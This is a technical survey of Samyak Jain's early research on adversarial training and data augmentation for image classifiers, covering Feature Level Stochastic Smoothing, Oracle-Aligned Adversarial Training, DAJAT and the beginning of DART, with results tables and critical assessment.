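# Samyak Jain's early research on adversarial robustness and generalization

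## Adversarial training and the first defences, 2020 to 2022

Samyak Jain is a machine learning researcher whose early work aimed to make image classifiers withstand small hostile changes to their input and stay accurate on images unlike those they were trained on. Jain did this work as a research intern at the Vision and AI Lab of the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore, while studying computer science at the Indian Institute of Technology (BHU) in Varanasi. Jain's CV dates the internship from May 2020 to May 2023 and names R. Venkatesh Babu as mentor. Jain's closest collaborator was Sravanti Addepalli, then a doctoral researcher in the lab, and they worked on four papers together. The publication list on Jain's website marks the two as equal contributors to each paper, along with Gaurang Sriramanan on the first. Jain is now a PhD student at UC Berkeley, advised by Dawn Song and Stuart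 Russell, according to *Samyak Jain*, a profile page from the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit that funds Jain's fellowship.

### Adversarial examples and adversarial training

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a model misclassifies it. For images, the attacker may usually change every pixel, but each by no more than a fixed limit called the perturbation bound (ε). The standard bound is 8/255 of the pixel range, or about 3%. People cannot see a change this small on CIFAR-10, a dataset of 60,000 tiny photographs in ten classes such as frog and deer, but it can make a network predict an unrelated class with high confidence.

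Researchers therefore report two numbers for a classifier. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images it classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under attack, and it means little unless researchers also state the attack and the bound.

Adversarial training is the main defence, in a form that Aleksander Madry and colleagues proposed in 2018. It nests one optimisation inside another:

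min over weights θ of the average, over training images, of [ max over changes δ within ε of loss( f_θ(x + δ), y ) ]

The inner part is an attack, usually projected gradient descent (PGD), which starts from a random point near the image x. At each step, PGD computes how the loss depends on each pixel, moves every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the loss, and clips the result back to the bound. Training commonly uses ten steps. The outer part is ordinary training, in which the network adjusts its weights θ to give the true label y on the altered image. The attack must be run again on every batch because updating the weights changes the network's weak points.

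TRADES, a variant by Hongyang Zhang and colleagues, separates accuracy from consistency. It applies the usual classification loss to the clean image and adds a penalty, with weight β, for any difference between the predictions on the clean and the attacked image:

loss( f(x), y ) + β · KL( f(x + δ) ‖ f(x) )

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two probability distributions are. A larger β increases robustness but usually lowers clean accuracy. Dongxian Wu and colleagues then added adversarial weight perturbation (AWP). After finding the image perturbation δ, AWP briefly shifts the weights in the direction that raises the loss and trains the network to perform well even with the shifted weights. In networks trained this way, the loss changes slowly as the weights change, and robustness generalizes better to test images. TRADES with AWP was the leading method when Jain's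 team began, and the team mostly built on it. Some of the papers also use weight averaging, which keeps a running average of the weights during training and uses that average as the final network.

*VanillaBench* (2026) compares robust networks with normally trained ones of the same architecture and finds that the robust networks still have substantially lower clean accuracy. Robust accuracy also remains far from perfect. The ten CIFAR-10 networks that *Auto-ART* (2026) takes from a public leaderboard range from 43.21% to 70.69% at 8/255. The team's gains are often a point or two, which is small compared with that range.

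Measured robustness depends on the attack used to test it. A defence can make a gradient-based attack fail by giving it misleading gradients, without removing any adversarial examples. This is called gradient masking. In 2018, Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner showed that several published defences relied on it, and broke them with attacks designed to get around the misleading gradients. Since then, researchers have expected defences to be tested against strong and varied attacks. AutoAttack combines three gradient-based attacks with Square, which uses random search instead of gradients. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) still treats AutoAttack as the most reliable test. GAMA, an earlier attack from the Bangalore lab, is a strong gradient-based attack that needs less computation.

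The choice of attack affects measured robustness even without gradient masking. In *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022) tested one of their networks against a range of attacks at 8/255. The network classified 56.15% of the images correctly under thousand-step PGD and 50.88% under AutoAttack.

### Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing

The team presented its first defence at a CVPR workshop in 2021. It developed the defence because detectors, which are meant to recognise and reject adversarial inputs, can easily reject too many. Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing*, tested one of the best detectors, Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training, on images with random noise of only 1/255. It rejected 78.6% of them, although a normally trained network classified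 such images with 92.4% accuracy. A self-driving car that abstained this often would be dangerous at driving speed. The team wanted a network that classifies weakly attacked images correctly and abstains only on the hard ones.

An ordinary classifier turns an image into a list of features and the features into a class. In Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing, the first part of the network, the encoder, outputs two lists of 512 numbers for each image: a mean μ(x) and a variance Σ(x). The method then draws a random vector z from a standard normal distribution, multiplies it element by element by Σ(x), adds μ(x), and passes the result to the final layer. Each draw gives a slightly different feature vector and possibly a different class. At test time the network makes 100 draws. The prediction is the class with the most votes, but on CIFAR-10 the network abstains if that class has fewer than 33.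 Only the small final layer runs 100 times, so the computation grows by about 2%.

Training makes two updates per batch. The first uses attacked images, with an AWP step, and adds three penalties to the classification loss. One pulls the encodings towards a standard normal distribution so that they can be sampled, another pulls the encoding of each attacked image towards that of the clean original, and the third penalizes differences between predictions made with and without noise. The second update is similar but uses clean images, to keep their votes consistent. Most of the robustness comes from the penalty that pulls attacked encodings towards clean ones. Without it, robust accuracy after rejection fell from 56.16% to 41.92%.

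The main CIFAR-10 result is 56.16%, under an ensemble of six attacks at 8/255. AWP, which rejected images using its ordinary confidence score, reached 53.01%. Without rejection or noise, the method scored 50.64% and AWP scored 49.80%. Voting without rejection gave 51.00%, so most of the advantage over AWP appears only when the network can reject images.

The after-rejection score is the share of test images that the network accepts and classifies correctly under every attack, divided by the sum of that share and the share that it accepts and gets wrong under at least one attack. These two shares were 43.16% and 33.69% for the new method, and 44.06% and 39.05% for AWP. The new method scored higher because it rejected more of the images it would have got wrong, although it got slightly fewer right. This helps when an error does more harm than a rejection, but an attacker may also be satisfied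 with a rejection, and attacks could force one on 47.42% of the images, against 44.01% for AWP.

Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 held up with the noise off (80.51% against 80.58%) but dropped to 77.68% with voting. The drop was much larger on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes and a tenth as many training images for each: the network reached 51.86% without noise and 47.50% with voting, compared with 58.21% for AWP. Rejection raised both methods to about 74.3%, so the method can match AWP on clean CIFAR-100 images only by leaving many unanswered. Its robust accuracy after rejection was 29.95%, against 26.06% for the best alternative, plain PGD training.

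Addepalli and colleagues set the rejection threshold for each method so that at most 10% of the clean images were classified correctly but rejected as uncertain. They set it on the test set to hold every method to exactly the same rate. Fitting one number to 10,000 images cannot distort the results much, and the competing methods had the same advantage, but a held-out set would have given a more reliable estimate of how the system behaves in use.

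The larger doubt concerns the randomness. An attacker computes gradients on one random draw of the network, but the attack is then tested on another. *How Sampling Impacts the Robustness of Stochastic Neural Networks* (Däubener and Fischer, 2022) shows that robustness depends partly on the angle between the direction of the attack and the direction to the decision boundary at test time. Averaging gradients over more draws strengthens the attack by narrowing this angle, though never to zero. Drawing more samples at test time does not affect robustness.

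The team had anticipated the first point. It averaged gradients over up to 100 draws and found the attack no stronger than the standard one (accuracy was 54.60%, against 54.00% under the standard attack). It also designed ten attacks against the features, the votes and the rejection rule, and none lowered accuracy more than the main ensemble did. Under Square, an attack that doesn't use gradients, accuracy was 70.40% for the new method before rejection and 55.52% for AWP. The team took Square's weakness as a sign that the gradients were sound. But Square searches by comparing outputs, and noisy outputs also make it less effective, so the comparison is probably weaker evidence than usual when the network is random.

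The method's lead over AWP also depended on the choice of attacks. Under an ensemble of five attacks that included Square, the method scored 72.40% after rejection and AWP scored 63.38%, a lead of nine points. The lead fell to three points under the six attacks of the main evaluation, several of which target the margin between the top two classes.

Däubener and Fischer cite Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing as an example of smoothing, but their experiments use Bayesian networks, networks with noisy inputs and networks with dropout instead. No one seems to have tested the method independently since. Its most reliable result is the 0.84-point gain over AWP with the noise turned off, which makes the network deterministic.

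### Oracle-Aligned Adversarial Training

The second defence, presented at ECCV in 2022, was designed for larger bounds. Researchers had settled on a bound of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 because changes of that size leave an image looking the same, so its label is still correct. Real attackers have no reason to keep to that limit. At 16/255, about 6% of the pixel range, many altered images still look like the originals, but some do not. Addepalli and colleagues show an image of a frog that starts to look like a deer after an attack at this bound. Ordinary adversarial training teaches the network to label that image a frog, which conflicts with what the network learns from images of real deer.

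This conflict measurably reduces accuracy. When the team trained TRADES at 16/255 instead of 8/255, clean accuracy fell from 80.53% to 75.30%, and robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 fell from 49.42% to 35.12%. Robust accuracy fell even at the larger bound, from 19.27% to 10.10% under GAMA at 16/255. For plain PGD training, the same change raised robust accuracy under GAMA at 16/255 from 15.77% to 26.73% but lowered clean accuracy from 81.12% to 64.93%.

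The team uses a toy model from Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues to explain why an attack would look like a deer when attacks on ordinary networks look like static. The label y is +1 or −1. One feature, x₁, equals y with probability p, say 90%, and −y otherwise. There are also d other features, where d is large. Each follows a normal distribution with mean m·y and variance 1, where m is small, so each alone is barely useful for predicting the label. But their average has mean m·y and variance 1/d. If m exceeds 3/√d, a classifier that uses only this average is right more than 99% of the time.

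It is also fragile. Suppose d is 900 and m is 0.1. An attacker who may shift every feature by 2m = 0.2 can move the mean of each weak feature from 0.1·y to −0.1·y, which reduces accuracy to below 1%. The same shift cannot change the sign of the strong feature x₁, which is always +1 or −1. A classifier that uses only x₁ is therefore right just 90% of the time, but the attack does not lower its accuracy.

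The team identifies x₁ with what a person sees and the weak features with spurious ones, patterns that correlate with the label but don't define the class. Under this interpretation, attacks on an ordinary network leave the visible content unchanged, while attacks on a robust network have to alter it. This matches the pictures, but it depends on an assumption. Nothing in the mathematics makes x₁ the visible feature, and the weak features together predict the label better than x₁ does. The model shows how the two kinds of attack could arise, but not which features of real photographs people rely on.

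The paper calls a person's judgement of an image the "Oracle". Asking people to label attacked images during training would cost too much, so Oracle-Aligned Adversarial Training constructs images that should either change that judgement or leave it unchanged. The perturbation bound stays at 4/255 for the first quarter of training, then rises steadily to 16/255. Up to 12/255, the network trains in the usual way, with TRADES-AWP as the base. After that, training alternates between two steps from one batch to the next.

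One step deals with images whose appearance may have changed. It runs a strong attack at a reference bound of 24/255, which gives a large change δ_big, and clips that to the current bound to get δ. The network then learns to match a mixed target:

α · f(x) + (1 − α) · f(x + δ_big)

Here f(x) is the network's prediction on the clean image, and f(x + δ_big) is its prediction on the heavily altered one, which stands in for what a person would see. The weight α falls from 1 to 0.8. In the paper's main text α rises, but the schedule in the supplement lowers it, and only that fits the method. Suppose the network gives 100% probability to frog for the clean image and to deer for the heavily altered one. Once α reaches 0.8, the target for the image in between is 80% frog and 20% deer. Using the network's prediction as a stand-in is circular, because its mistakes also count as human judgement, but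 the prediction on the clean image still has most of the weight at α = 0.8.

The other step looks for attacks that leave the appearance alone. It raises the classification loss while holding down a perceptual distance:

loss( f(x + δ), y ) − λ · LPIPS( x, x + δ )

LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity) compares two images by the features they produce inside a network, and it agrees well with people's judgements of similarity. The usual version uses a normally trained AlexNet. The team found that this version did not distinguish attacks that change an image's appearance from attacks that do not, whereas a version using an adversarially trained network did. The method therefore measures the distance with a running average of the network being trained, and raises λ from 0 to 1. The target for these images is the clean prediction, since a person should still see the same thing.

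On WideResNet-34-10, a large network, the method reached 58.04% on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at 8/255, compared with 56.17% for AWP. At 16/255, it reached 35.31% under a combination of Square and Ray-S, two attacks that need no gradients, compared with 30.87% for AWP. Clean accuracy was nearly the same, at 85.32% and 85.36%. The gain at 8/255 is more surprising, because the other methods the team tried lost robustness there when trained at 16/255. It is also unlikely to be due to chance, since the lead under GAMA on the smaller ResNet-18 was 1.34 points, and the standard deviation across three training runs was about 0.1. Training took no longer than with AWP.

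The team also removed the new parts one by one, on ResNet-18 and CIFAR-10. All figures are percentages.

| Training | Clean | GAMA, 8/255 | GAMA, 16/255 | Square, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 80.24 | 51.40 | 22.73 | 31.16 |
| Without LPIPS | 78.47 | 50.60 | 24.05 | 31.37 |
| Without the mixed target | 79.29 | 50.60 | 23.65 | 31.23 |
| Without either | 77.16 | 50.49 | 24.93 | 32.01 |
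| Without either, bound fixed at 16/255 | 71.64 | 47.59 | 25.91 | 31.75 |

The model in the last row was trained with something close to plain adversarial training at the large bound. It scores about three points higher than the full method under GAMA at 16/255, but almost nine points lower in clean accuracy. The full method is slightly behind even under Square, which the team chose because it should preserve appearance. The two new steps in Oracle-Aligned Adversarial Training improve clean accuracy and robustness at 8/255 but slightly reduce robustness at 16/255, which makes the method a better compromise than plain training.

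The 16/255 figures are harder to interpret. The full method's accuracy is 22.73% under the GAMA attack and 31.16% under Square. The team attributes much of that gap to images that GAMA changed enough to alter what a person would see, so that a different prediction is not an error, but no people labelled the attacked images to confirm this. A test based on image contrast offers indirect support. A change of 16/255 can hardly alter what a person sees in a high-contrast image, but it can in a low-contrast one. When the team sorted the test images by contrast, the method's lead over AWP grew as contrast rose. This would be expected if the network had become more stable on images whose original label still holds and less stable on the others.

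By April 2026, the large network had fallen to 39th on CIFAR-10 in a copy of RobustBench, the public leaderboard that ranks defences by their accuracy under AutoAttack. Several of the entries above it trained on extra real or synthetic images. The network also used AutoAugment, a standard set of image alterations that had lowered the robust accuracy of AWP under GAMA from 56.34% to 52.62%. The team's next paper addressed this problem.

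## Making data augmentation work in adversarial training, 2022

Data augmentation gives a network more varied training images without anyone collecting new ones. AutoAugment does this with 25 recipes, each a chain of two operations such as rotating an image, shifting its colours or raising its contrast. An automated search chose the recipes that most improved ordinary classifiers. Several groups had found that no augmentation beyond small crops and horizontal flips helped adversarial training, even though it needs far more data than ordinary training and so should have benefited at least as much.

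Addepalli, Jain and Babu (2022), in *Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training*, reproduced the problem on CIFAR-10. Adding AutoAugment to the crops and flips lowered robust accuracy under the GAMA attack from 50.00% to 48.11% on the small ResNet-18 and from 55.58% to 53.99% on WideResNet-34-10, while clean accuracy barely changed. Crops and flips alone did help, since ResNet-18 reached only 43.64% robust accuracy without any augmentation. The team proposed Diverse Augmentation-based Joint Adversarial Training (DAJAT), which trains the network on simple and complex versions of each image and partly separates how it processes them.

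### Why AutoAugment lowered robustness

The team treats augmentation as a case of domain generalization, in which a network trains on one kind of data (augmented images) and faces another at test time (unaltered images). In 2010, Shai Ben-David and colleagues published an upper bound on the error in this situation:

error on test data ≤ error on augmented data + ½ · d(augmented, test) + λ

The distance d is large if two networks of the given type can disagree much more often on one kind of data than on the other. The last term, λ, is the lowest combined error that any single network of that type could reach on both kinds.

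Augmentation can lower some of these terms and raise others. Variety reduces overfitting, which lowers the error on augmented data. Stronger alterations move the images further from the test set, which increases d. A small network may also be unable to fit both kinds of data well, which keeps the other two terms high. In ordinary training, the benefit of variety outweighs these harms. Addepalli and colleagues argue that adversarial training reverses this, because keeping predictions steady around every image already uses much of the network's capacity. Attacks also work on pixels, and a recoloured frog is far from the original in pixel values even though it is plainly the same frog.

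The team calls this a conjecture. A higher upper bound does not necessarily mean a higher error, and the team did not measure d or λ. There is decent evidence that capacity matters. The ResNet-18 trained with AutoAugment correctly classified 82.54% of unaltered test images but only 76.40% of images altered by AutoAugment, the kind it had trained on.

The evidence on distance is weaker. The team measured it with the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares two sets of images by the features a trained network extracts from them. The distance between unaltered images and those altered by AutoAugment rose from 37.62 before an attack to 43.75 after it, which the team takes as a sign that attacks widen the gap. But the distance for images with only crops and flips rose more, from 24.02 to 33.41, even though those changes help adversarial training.

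### How DAJAT trains a network

DAJAT makes three copies of every training image. One, the simple copy, gets only a random crop and perhaps a flip. The other two, the complex copies, go through AutoAugment before being cropped and perhaps flipped. DAJAT attacks each copy by searching for the change δ that moves the network's prediction furthest from its prediction on the unattacked copy. It then perturbs the weights, as in TRADES-AWP, using only the simple copy to save time. Finally, it updates the network on all three copies.

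The copies share the whole network except for batch normalization. A batch normalization layer takes each feature, subtracts its mean over the current batch of images, divides by its standard deviation, then multiplies by a learned scale and adds a learned shift. At test time, the layer uses running averages of the mean and standard deviation from training. Recoloured images have different statistics from ordinary photographs, so the values in a shared layer would fit neither exactly. DAJAT therefore keeps one set of averages, scales and shifts for simple copies and another for complex copies.

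The second set increases the parameter count by 0.05% during training. The finished network uses only the simple set, because test images resemble the simple copies. When the team switched a trained WideResNet-34-10 to the complex set, its robust accuracy under GAMA fell from 57.22% to 44.45%.

Let L(x) be the TRADES loss on one copy x, here with the clean prediction first in the divergence. The full loss for an image is the average of L over its three copies plus a penalty for disagreement among them:

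L_DAJAT = ⅓ · [ L(x₀) + L(x₁) + L(x₂) ] + w · JS( p₀, p₁, p₂ )

Here x₀ is the simple copy, x₁ and x₂ are the complex ones, and p₀, p₁ and p₂ are the network's predictions on them before the attack. JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how far the predictions lie from their average M:

JS = ⅓ · [ KL( p₀ ‖ M ) + KL( p₁ ‖ M ) + KL( p₂ ‖ M ) ], with M = ⅓ · ( p₀ + p₁ + p₂ )

All of these terms use the perturbed weights. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the team set the TRADES weight β to 9 and w to 2. Suppose the network gives "frog" a probability of 90% on the simple copy and 60% and 30% on the complex ones. The average is 60%, and the penalty pushes the 90% and 30% predictions towards it. The team says the simple copy guides the complex ones. Since the formula treats all three copies alike, the simple copy can do this only because it is usually easier for the network to classify.

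### A cheaper attack

Attacking three copies with the usual ten steps would triple the computation needed for the attack, so DAJAT uses two steps per copy. Short attacks make gradient masking more likely. When the team cut TRADES-AWP to two steps on WideResNet-34-10, robust accuracy under GAMA fell from 54.76% at its best point in training to 44.87% at the end.

The remedy, Ascending Constraint Adversarial Training (ACAT), mostly changes the training schedule. The perturbation bound increases linearly from zero to 8/255 while the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, falls from 0.2 to almost zero along a cosine curve. The attacks are therefore strongest when the weights are changing least. Halfway through training, the bound is 4/255 and the learning rate is 0.1. At three quarters, they are 6/255 and about 0.03.

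ACAT also relies on weight perturbation and weight averaging to keep the loss smooth as the weights change. The team conjectures that this smoothness keeps good weights for a slightly larger bound close to the current ones, and gives an argument for this but not a proof. The same WideResNet finished at 55.58% and did not collapse late in training.

The team also tested the smoothing on a network that ACAT had trained up to 7.25/255, continuing its training at 7.5/255 with one-step attacks, which are especially prone to gradient masking. A stronger weight perturbation and a lower learning rate each delayed the collapse. In the CV, Jain lists this as a demonstration that smoothing can help prevent "catastrophic overfitting", the usual name for such a collapse. The claim is fair, although the experiment followed only one network.

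DAJAT takes six attack steps per image instead of ten, with two on the simple copy and four on the complex ones. The extra copies use up most of the time this saves, because the network also has to process them when it updates its weights. On ResNet-18, one epoch (a full pass through the training images) took 219 seconds with DAJAT and 228 seconds with TRADES-AWP. ACAT without the extra copies took 95 seconds.

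### Results

The table compares DAJAT with TRADES-AWP, both with weight averaging. Robust accuracy is measured under AutoAttack at 8/255, and all figures except the epochs are percentages. Imagenette is a set of larger photographs in ten classes.

| Dataset and network | Epochs | TRADES-AWP, clean | TRADES-AWP, robust | DAJAT, clean | DAJAT, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 110 | 80.41 | 49.67 | 85.99 | 51.48 |
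| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 200 | 81.99 | 51.45 | 85.71 | 52.50 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-34-10 | 110 | 85.10 | 55.87 | 88.90 | 56.96 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-34-10 | 200 | 85.36 | 56.17 | 88.71 | 57.81 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 110 | 59.88 | 25.52 | 66.84 | 27.32 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-34-10 | 110 | 62.73 | 29.59 | 68.74 | 31.30 |
| Imagenette, ResNet-18 | 110 | 82.03 | 56.89 | 86.01 | 62.31 |

On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, DAJAT reaches 51.48% robust accuracy after 110 epochs, practically the same as the 51.45% that TRADES-AWP reaches after 200. DAJAT's clean accuracy is four points higher (85.99% against 81.99%), and its training takes a little over half as long. When DAJAT also trains for 200 epochs, it leads by about a point in robust accuracy. That version increases the number of attack steps from two to five during training, so each epoch takes more computation than in the 110-epoch version.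 The one-point lead is much larger than the standard deviation of 0.07 points under GAMA, measured over three runs of the 110-epoch version.

The gains are larger where training images are scarcer relative to the difficulty of the task, as on CIFAR-100 and Imagenette, which fits the idea that augmentation makes up for missing data. The CIFAR-100 results also give some support to the capacity argument, since the gain in robust accuracy grew from 1.71 points on WideResNet-34-10 to 2.72 on the larger WideResNet-34-20.

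DAJAT also improves accuracy on images degraded by common corruptions such as noise and blur. On corrupted CIFAR-100 images, a WideResNet-34-10 trained with DAJAT for 200 epochs scored 56.95%, against 48.95% for TRADES-AWP. But DAJAT does worse than TRADES-AWP against attacks larger than those used in training. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 16/255 was 16.33% with DAJAT and 19.23% with TRADES-AWP. Combining DAJAT with Oracle-Aligned Adversarial Training avoided this loss, raising that method's accuracy from 50.88% to 52.21% at 8/255 and from 22.05% to 22.78% at 16/255.

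### Which parts matter

Separate batch normalization matters most. In a version with three complex copies per image on ResNet-18, sharing a single set of normalization values lowered robust accuracy under GAMA from 51.81% to 43.57%. Also removing the Jensen–Shannon term lowered it to 4.20%. But with separate normalization, removing the term lowered robust accuracy by only 0.14 points and clean accuracy by 1.36 points. The 4.20% therefore reflects a failed training run and is a poor guide to the term's usual contribution.

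Sharing the layers does not always do so much damage. On WideResNet-34-10 with two complex copies, it lowered robust accuracy from 57.22% to 53.86%. The team also trained a ResNet-18 with ACAT, which does not split its layers, on batches that were half simple and half complex. The network reached 50.01%, which is no better than training on simple images alone but is not a severe failure. The severe failure seems to depend on how DAJAT combines several copies of the same image in a small network.

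AutoAugment contributes less robustness than the headline comparison suggests. When the team used only crops and flips on the two extra copies, ResNet-18 reached 51.09% robust accuracy under GAMA and 83.62% clean accuracy. With AutoAugment, it reached 51.71% and 85.99%. ACAT with one extra copy, using only crops and flips, had scored 50.00% and 82.41%, so more than half of the robust gain came from the rest of the method, while AutoAugment supplied most of the clean gain. This split is approximate because the paper's robust accuracy for that single-copy setup ranges from 49.88% to 51.30%.

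DAJAT also works with other augmentations. For example, altering brightness had lowered robust accuracy to 46.42% when the team used it alone, but adding a second copy with altered brightness gave 50.94%. This flexibility is probably DAJAT's most useful property, since researchers don't have to search for augmentations that suit adversarial training. The team mixed augmentations again in DART, its 2023 method for training several copies of a network and averaging their weights.

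### Was DAJAT the first?

In the CV, Jain claims to have shown "for the first time" that adversarial training can use augmentations effectively. As worded, this is wrong, because a DeepMind team had made almost the same claim in *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness*, a preprint from March 2021, nineteen months before DAJAT appeared. Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues gave a fuller account later that year in *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness*.

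They mainly used CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one image into another and mixes the two labels in proportion to the area each image covers. They combined it with weight averaging and trained for 400 epochs. On CIFAR-10, CutMix raised robust accuracy from 55.13% to 58.09% on WideResNet-34-10, and from 57.17% to 60.07% on WideResNet-70-16, which has 267 million parameters.

Rebuffi and colleagues explain the gain by robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy late in adversarial training keeps rising on the training images but starts to fall on test images. CutMix prevents this fall, so snapshots of the network from different points in training are about equally good but make different mistakes. On 10,000 test images, each of three snapshots from one run made an average of 888 errors that the other two did not. Averaging the snapshots' weights offsets their individual errors. With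 ordinary crops, the later snapshots are worse, so including too many of them in the average reduces robustness. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) still lists augmentation among the remedies for robust overfitting.

Rebuffi and colleagues suggested that augmentations for adversarial training have to preserve low-level features such as local colour and texture. AutoAugment often changes these, so the DAJAT team presented its results as evidence against the suggestion. But Rebuffi and colleagues had already obtained a modest gain from AutoAugment, which raised robust accuracy on WideResNet-28-10 from 54.44% to 55.68% when combined with weight averaging. Jain's team had also reported gains from AutoAugment in its paper on Oracle-Aligned Adversarial Training, and described them there as contrary to earlier work.

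The results support a narrower claim, that DAJAT made strong augmentation useful on small networks without the loss of clean accuracy seen with CutMix, and on a much shorter schedule. On ResNet-18, CutMix raised robust accuracy from 50.52% to 52.28% but lowered clean accuracy from 83.12% to 80.57%. DAJAT's 200-epoch network reached about the same robust accuracy, 52.50%, with a clean accuracy of 85.71%. The two groups used slightly different attacks and network details, but those are unlikely to explain the five-point difference in clean accuracy.

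The lead over CutMix looks larger than this in the DAJAT paper. After 110 epochs on WideResNet-34-10, DAJAT scored 60.97% under a 40-step PGD attack, and the CutMix method scored 57.60%. But TRADES-AWP scored 59.13% without special augmentation. Much of the difference therefore comes from the weight perturbation, which the CutMix method lacked. When trained for its full 400 epochs, CutMix matches DAJAT's 57.81% on the same architecture.

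### Adversarial training on CIFAR since 2022

DAJAT was one way to make up for a shortage of training images. The field's biggest gains since then have come from generating more images with diffusion models, which learn to produce them by removing noise step by step. In the April 2026 copy of RobustBench, a 2023 network trained with 50 million generated images has 70.69% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. The record is 73.71%, set by a 2024 network that used 300 million. A later entry, MeanSparse, scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, but an attack adapted to it reduced that to 73.10%.

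DAJAT's ResNet-18 is 70th on that list, and its WideResNet-34-10 is 40th, one place behind Oracle-Aligned Adversarial Training. The team's two methods still hold the top two places among WideResNet-34-10 entries trained without additional data. The list contains only networks that researchers submitted, so it may miss better ones.

On CIFAR-100, DAJAT ranks 18th on RobustBench, with 31.85% robust accuracy. The record is 42.66%, also achieved with 50 million synthetic images. A 2024 method with a different training loss has overtaken DAJAT on the same architecture, reaching 31.91% without AutoAugment and 32.52% with it. This suggests that AutoAugment can help other methods too. DAJAT's clean accuracy is still almost three points higher than the newer method's.

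Work on small networks without additional data has continued, with modest results. *Parameter Interpolation Adversarial Training for Robust Image Classification* (2025) reaches 26.09% accuracy under AutoAttack with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, below DAJAT's 27.67%. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, one ResNet-18 reaches 49.27% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the most damaging attack. The method is added to existing training schemes, so its absolute score depends heavily on which scheme is used.

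The benefit of augmentation also depends on whether additional images are used. When Rebuffi and colleagues added 500,000 outside images, CutMix lowered robust accuracy on WideResNet-28-10 from 63.05% to 62.06%, though it still helped the much larger WideResNet-70-16. They suggest that the smaller network lacked the capacity to benefit from both the added images and CutMix. DAJAT is therefore likely to be most useful when good additional data is unavailable and the network must stay small.

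Adding data and computation also has limits. In *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (2023), Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues found that extra computation improves adversarial training less than it improves ordinary training. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues trained the 73.71% network and used hundreds of training runs to estimate how robustness grows with network size, data and image quality. They predict that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 will level off near 90%. Reaching human performance with current methods would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of the time.

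Bartoldson and colleagues then compared people with their best network. Three members of the team classified the 2,629 attacked test images that the network had got wrong. Assuming that people would classify the other 7,371 correctly, the team put average human accuracy at 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling. They judged 727 of the images invalid because they no longer clearly showed the labelled class. Three annotators from one team are a small sample, and they also misclassified some of the images before the attack. But the attacks stayed within the standard bound of 8/255, so the conflict that Oracle-Aligned Adversarial Training addressed at 16/255 seems to arise there too, once a network is robust enough that an attack has to change what the image shows to fool it.

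## DART: training several copies of a network and averaging their weights, 2023

DAJAT's results suggested that a network that must also resist attacks has little capacity left for heavily altered images. In their next paper, *DART*, Jain, Addepalli and colleagues (2023) turned from attacks to generalization, meaning accuracy on new images of familiar or unfamiliar kinds. They proposed Diversify-Aggregate-Repeat Training, which trains several copies of a network on differently altered images, averages their weights, restarts every copy from the average, and repeats these steps until training ends.

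### Loss barriers and earlier averaging methods

Averaging two networks means averaging each weight in one with the corresponding weight in the other. This usually fails if the networks were trained separately from different random starting points. They may hold similar features in different places, so the average mixes weights that have unrelated functions. In *PopulAtion Parameter Averaging (PAPA)*, Jolicoeur-Martineau, Gervais and colleagues (2023) averaged independently trained CIFAR networks. The averaged networks scored between 1% and 45%, compared with 73% to 81% for the individual networks. Trying to align matching features first did not solve the problem.

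Whether averaging works depends on the loss along the straight line between the two sets of weights, θ₁ and θ₂. The loss barrier is the largest rise on that line:

barrier = max over α from 0 to 1 of [ L( α·θ₁ + (1 − α)·θ₂ ) − α·L(θ₁) − (1 − α)·L(θ₂) ]

L is the loss. Jain and colleagues define the barrier more simply, as the highest loss on the line. Networks with almost no barrier between them have linear mode connectivity, and researchers describe them as lying in the same basin. In 2020, Jonathan Frankle and colleagues showed that networks that share the early part of their training and then separate tend to stay connected in this way.

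Several earlier methods also average weights. Stochastic Weight Averaging (SWA), from 2018, averages snapshots from late in a single training run. SWAD, a 2021 variant for domain generalization, averages the weights from every step while the validation loss is low. Model Soups, from 2022, averages several networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights with different settings. These methods use the average only as the final network, whereas DART continues training from each average.

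### Mixed-Training and the case for specialists

DART grew out of an experiment on CIFAR-100 with ResNet-18. The team trained three networks for 200 epochs each, using a different augmentation for each network: AutoAugment, CutMix or Cutout, which blanks out a square of the image. On unaltered test images, the three networks scored 79.18%, 80.54% and 77.99%, respectively. A single network trained on all three augmentations, with one chosen at random for each image, scored 81.43%. The team called this method Mixed-Training. An ensemble that averaged the predictions of the first three networks scored 83.61%.

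The team again attributes the difference to capacity, arguing that one network cannot fit such varied images as well as three can. Its other measurements only partly support this. On test images altered by CutMix, the CutMix specialist beat the mixed network by 77.35% to 73.20%, but the mixed network beat the Cutout and AutoAugment specialists on their own kinds of image. Combining any set of networks also tends to raise accuracy, and the team did not test an ensemble of three mixed networks.

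An ensemble of three networks takes three times as much compute for each prediction as a single network. The team designed DART to get some of the benefit of an ensemble from one network.

### A DART run, step by step

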